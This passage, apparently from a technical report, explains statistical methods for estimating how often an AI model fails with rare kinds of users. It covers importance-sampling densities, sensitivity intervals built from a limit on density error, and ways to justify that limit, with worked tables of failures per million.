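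An estimate of zero has a finite loss, but the size of that loss depends largely on the choice of ε. With α = 2, the loss is roughly R/ε, so halving ε doubles it. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the ranking of methods stayed the same as ε varied over four orders of magnitude.

Computing the score also requires knowing the true rate. Even with reference values from about four billion random inputs, Parulekar and Liu had only about four occurrences from which to estimate a probability of one in a billion, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. An evaluator can therefore use the score to choose a density by testing it on failures common enough to measure, but not to confirm the estimate for the rarest failure.

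### Recomputing the rate under several densities

These checks will leave some uncertainty about the density, so the evaluator should report how much the failure rate depends on it. This requires no new tests, because the histories and the judge's verdicts stay the same and only the weights change. The next table varies the share of users who are both isolated and confirmation-seeking, while keeping the total share of isolated users at 2% and of confirmation-seeking users at 1%.

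| Assumed share with both traits | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0% (the traits never occur together) | 4.0 |
| 0.02% (independence) | 5.9 |
| 0.057% (odds ratio of 3) | 9.5 |
| 0.1% (log count) | 13.8 |
| 1% (all confirmation-seeking users are isolated) | 102 |

The first and last rows are the logical limits for an evaluator who knows only how common each trait is. Those frequencies are compatible with any value from 4.0 to 102, so reporting only the 5.9 would hide that range.

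Similar rates from several densities are weak evidence that the rates are right, especially if the densities come from the same logs. Suppose half of the conversations by users with both traits are missing from a log because those users opted out of sharing their data. Five densities fitted to this log might all put the group's share within 5% of the logged figure of 0.05%. Their estimates would then lie between 8.5 and 9.0 per million, far below the true 13.8. The narrow range shows only that the five densities fit the same log similarly. Resampling the log to measure statistical error would also miss the problem, because every resample comes from the same incomplete log.

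Disagreement between densities is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. But the density that differs most from the others may be the best. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b differed most from the other simulators, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41, yet it came closest to real users on writing tasks (although its training data overlapped with the test conversations). Agreement is better evidence when the densities have separate sources of error, such as when one comes from logs and the other from a survey of people who use the assistant.

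### Intervals from a limit on the ratio

Trying a few densities misses errors that none of them contains, so an alternative is to assume a limit Λ on how wrong p̂ can be and work out every failure rate consistent with that limit. Statisticians do this for weighted comparisons of treated and untreated people, where an unmeasured characteristic may have distorted the weights. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) limits the odds ratio between the assumed and true probabilities of selection. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) instead requires the ratio of the ideal weight to the one used to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. In importance sampling q is known, so this ratio is p/p̂.

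If p̂ covers every history where the assistant can fail, and p/p̂ lies between 1/Λ and Λ on all of them, the true rate lies between R̂/Λ and ΛR̂. These bounds can be tightened slightly because the true probabilities must sum to 1. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) shows that, with this constraint, the worst-case weights take one of the two extreme values almost everywhere. In the worked example with Λ = 10, the failure rate is highest when each of the three risky groups is ten times as common as under p̂. The share of conversations from ordinary users must then fall from 97.0% to 70.2%, which gives an upper bound of 50 failures per million instead of the 59 given by ΛR̂.

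| Limit on the ratio | Failures per million | If the group shares must also sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 to 11.9 | 3.5 to 10.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 to 59 | 1.5 to 50 |

The true rate of 13.8 is outside the range in the first row but inside the range in the second. The limit of 2 fails because users with both traits are five times as common as p-hat implies.

These intervals assume that the evaluator has run enough tests to know R̂ exactly. To include sampling error, the evaluator can resample the test results with replacement many times and compute both ends of the interval each time. The 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends form the final interval. With 10 million tests and a limit of 2, it runs from about 2.4 to 14.4 per million. This interval includes the true rate only because sampling error widens it. With a billion tests, it would shrink to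 between 2.9 and 12.2 per million and exclude the true rate.

Log counts can narrow the interval more reliably. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) finds the tightest interval for a given limit using conditions that the true weights must satisfy. An evaluator can use the group shares in the log as these conditions. After recalibration, the assumed limit has to cover only errors within groups. With a limit of 2, the rate lies between 6.9 and 27.5 per million. If the assistant is equally likely to fail on every history within a group, errors within that group add no uncertainty.

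An evaluator who can't settle on a limit Λ can instead report how large Λ must be to change the decision. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) describes raising Λ until the interval crosses a threshold and reporting that value. If a developer will release the assistant only when the failure rate is below 20 per million, an estimate of 5.9 per million supports release for any Λ below 3.4, while an estimate of 13.8 supports it only for Λ below 1.45.

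A common objection to such intervals is that they are too wide. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) calls them extremely conservative and instead limits an average squared error in the weights. That may work well for common outcomes, but for rare failures it has the same weakness as the chi-square divergence, which is also an average squared error. For rare failures, an average is useful only if taken over the histories where the assistant fails.

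### Justifying a limit

Counting logged histories is the best way to support an assumed limit on the density's error. If the log contains 1,000 histories from the group where most failures occur, the group's estimated share is very unlikely to be off by more than about 6% for the period and users the log covers. The limit must also allow for changes since that period, users missing from the log, and errors in the density within the group.

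Past releases provide evidence about changes in usage. Williams and colleagues measured the prefix error for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories and found that it was at most a factor of about 2.5. If a new category were just like those 20, its error would have a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the largest of theirs. A limit of 2 or 3 is therefore reasonable for a similar product and a failure of similar frequency, but not for a much rarer failure.

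For an outside researcher with old public data, a limit of 10 is more realistic, because it is close to the factor of 11 that covered 95% of the WildChat forecasts by Sheahan and Carroll. That factor is a cautious basis for a limit because it includes errors unrelated to the density. But this limit would be hard to defend in the categories most relevant to agents, where the errors were much larger.

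An evaluator can also measure the effect of a missing feature by rebuilding p-hat without a trait whose frequency they know and seeing how much the probabilities of failing histories change. In the worked example, leaving out the link between the two traits changes the probability of the most dangerous group by a factor of 5. A limit of 2 on the error factor is therefore too optimistic unless the evaluator has reason to think that no other link this strong is missing.

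Long conversations need wider limits because errors multiply over turns. No finite limit is justified for histories that have zero probability under p-hat, such as those containing results from a new tool. The evaluator can estimate their contribution to the failure rate separately. If the assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, they add 1 failure per million for every 1% of real use they make up.
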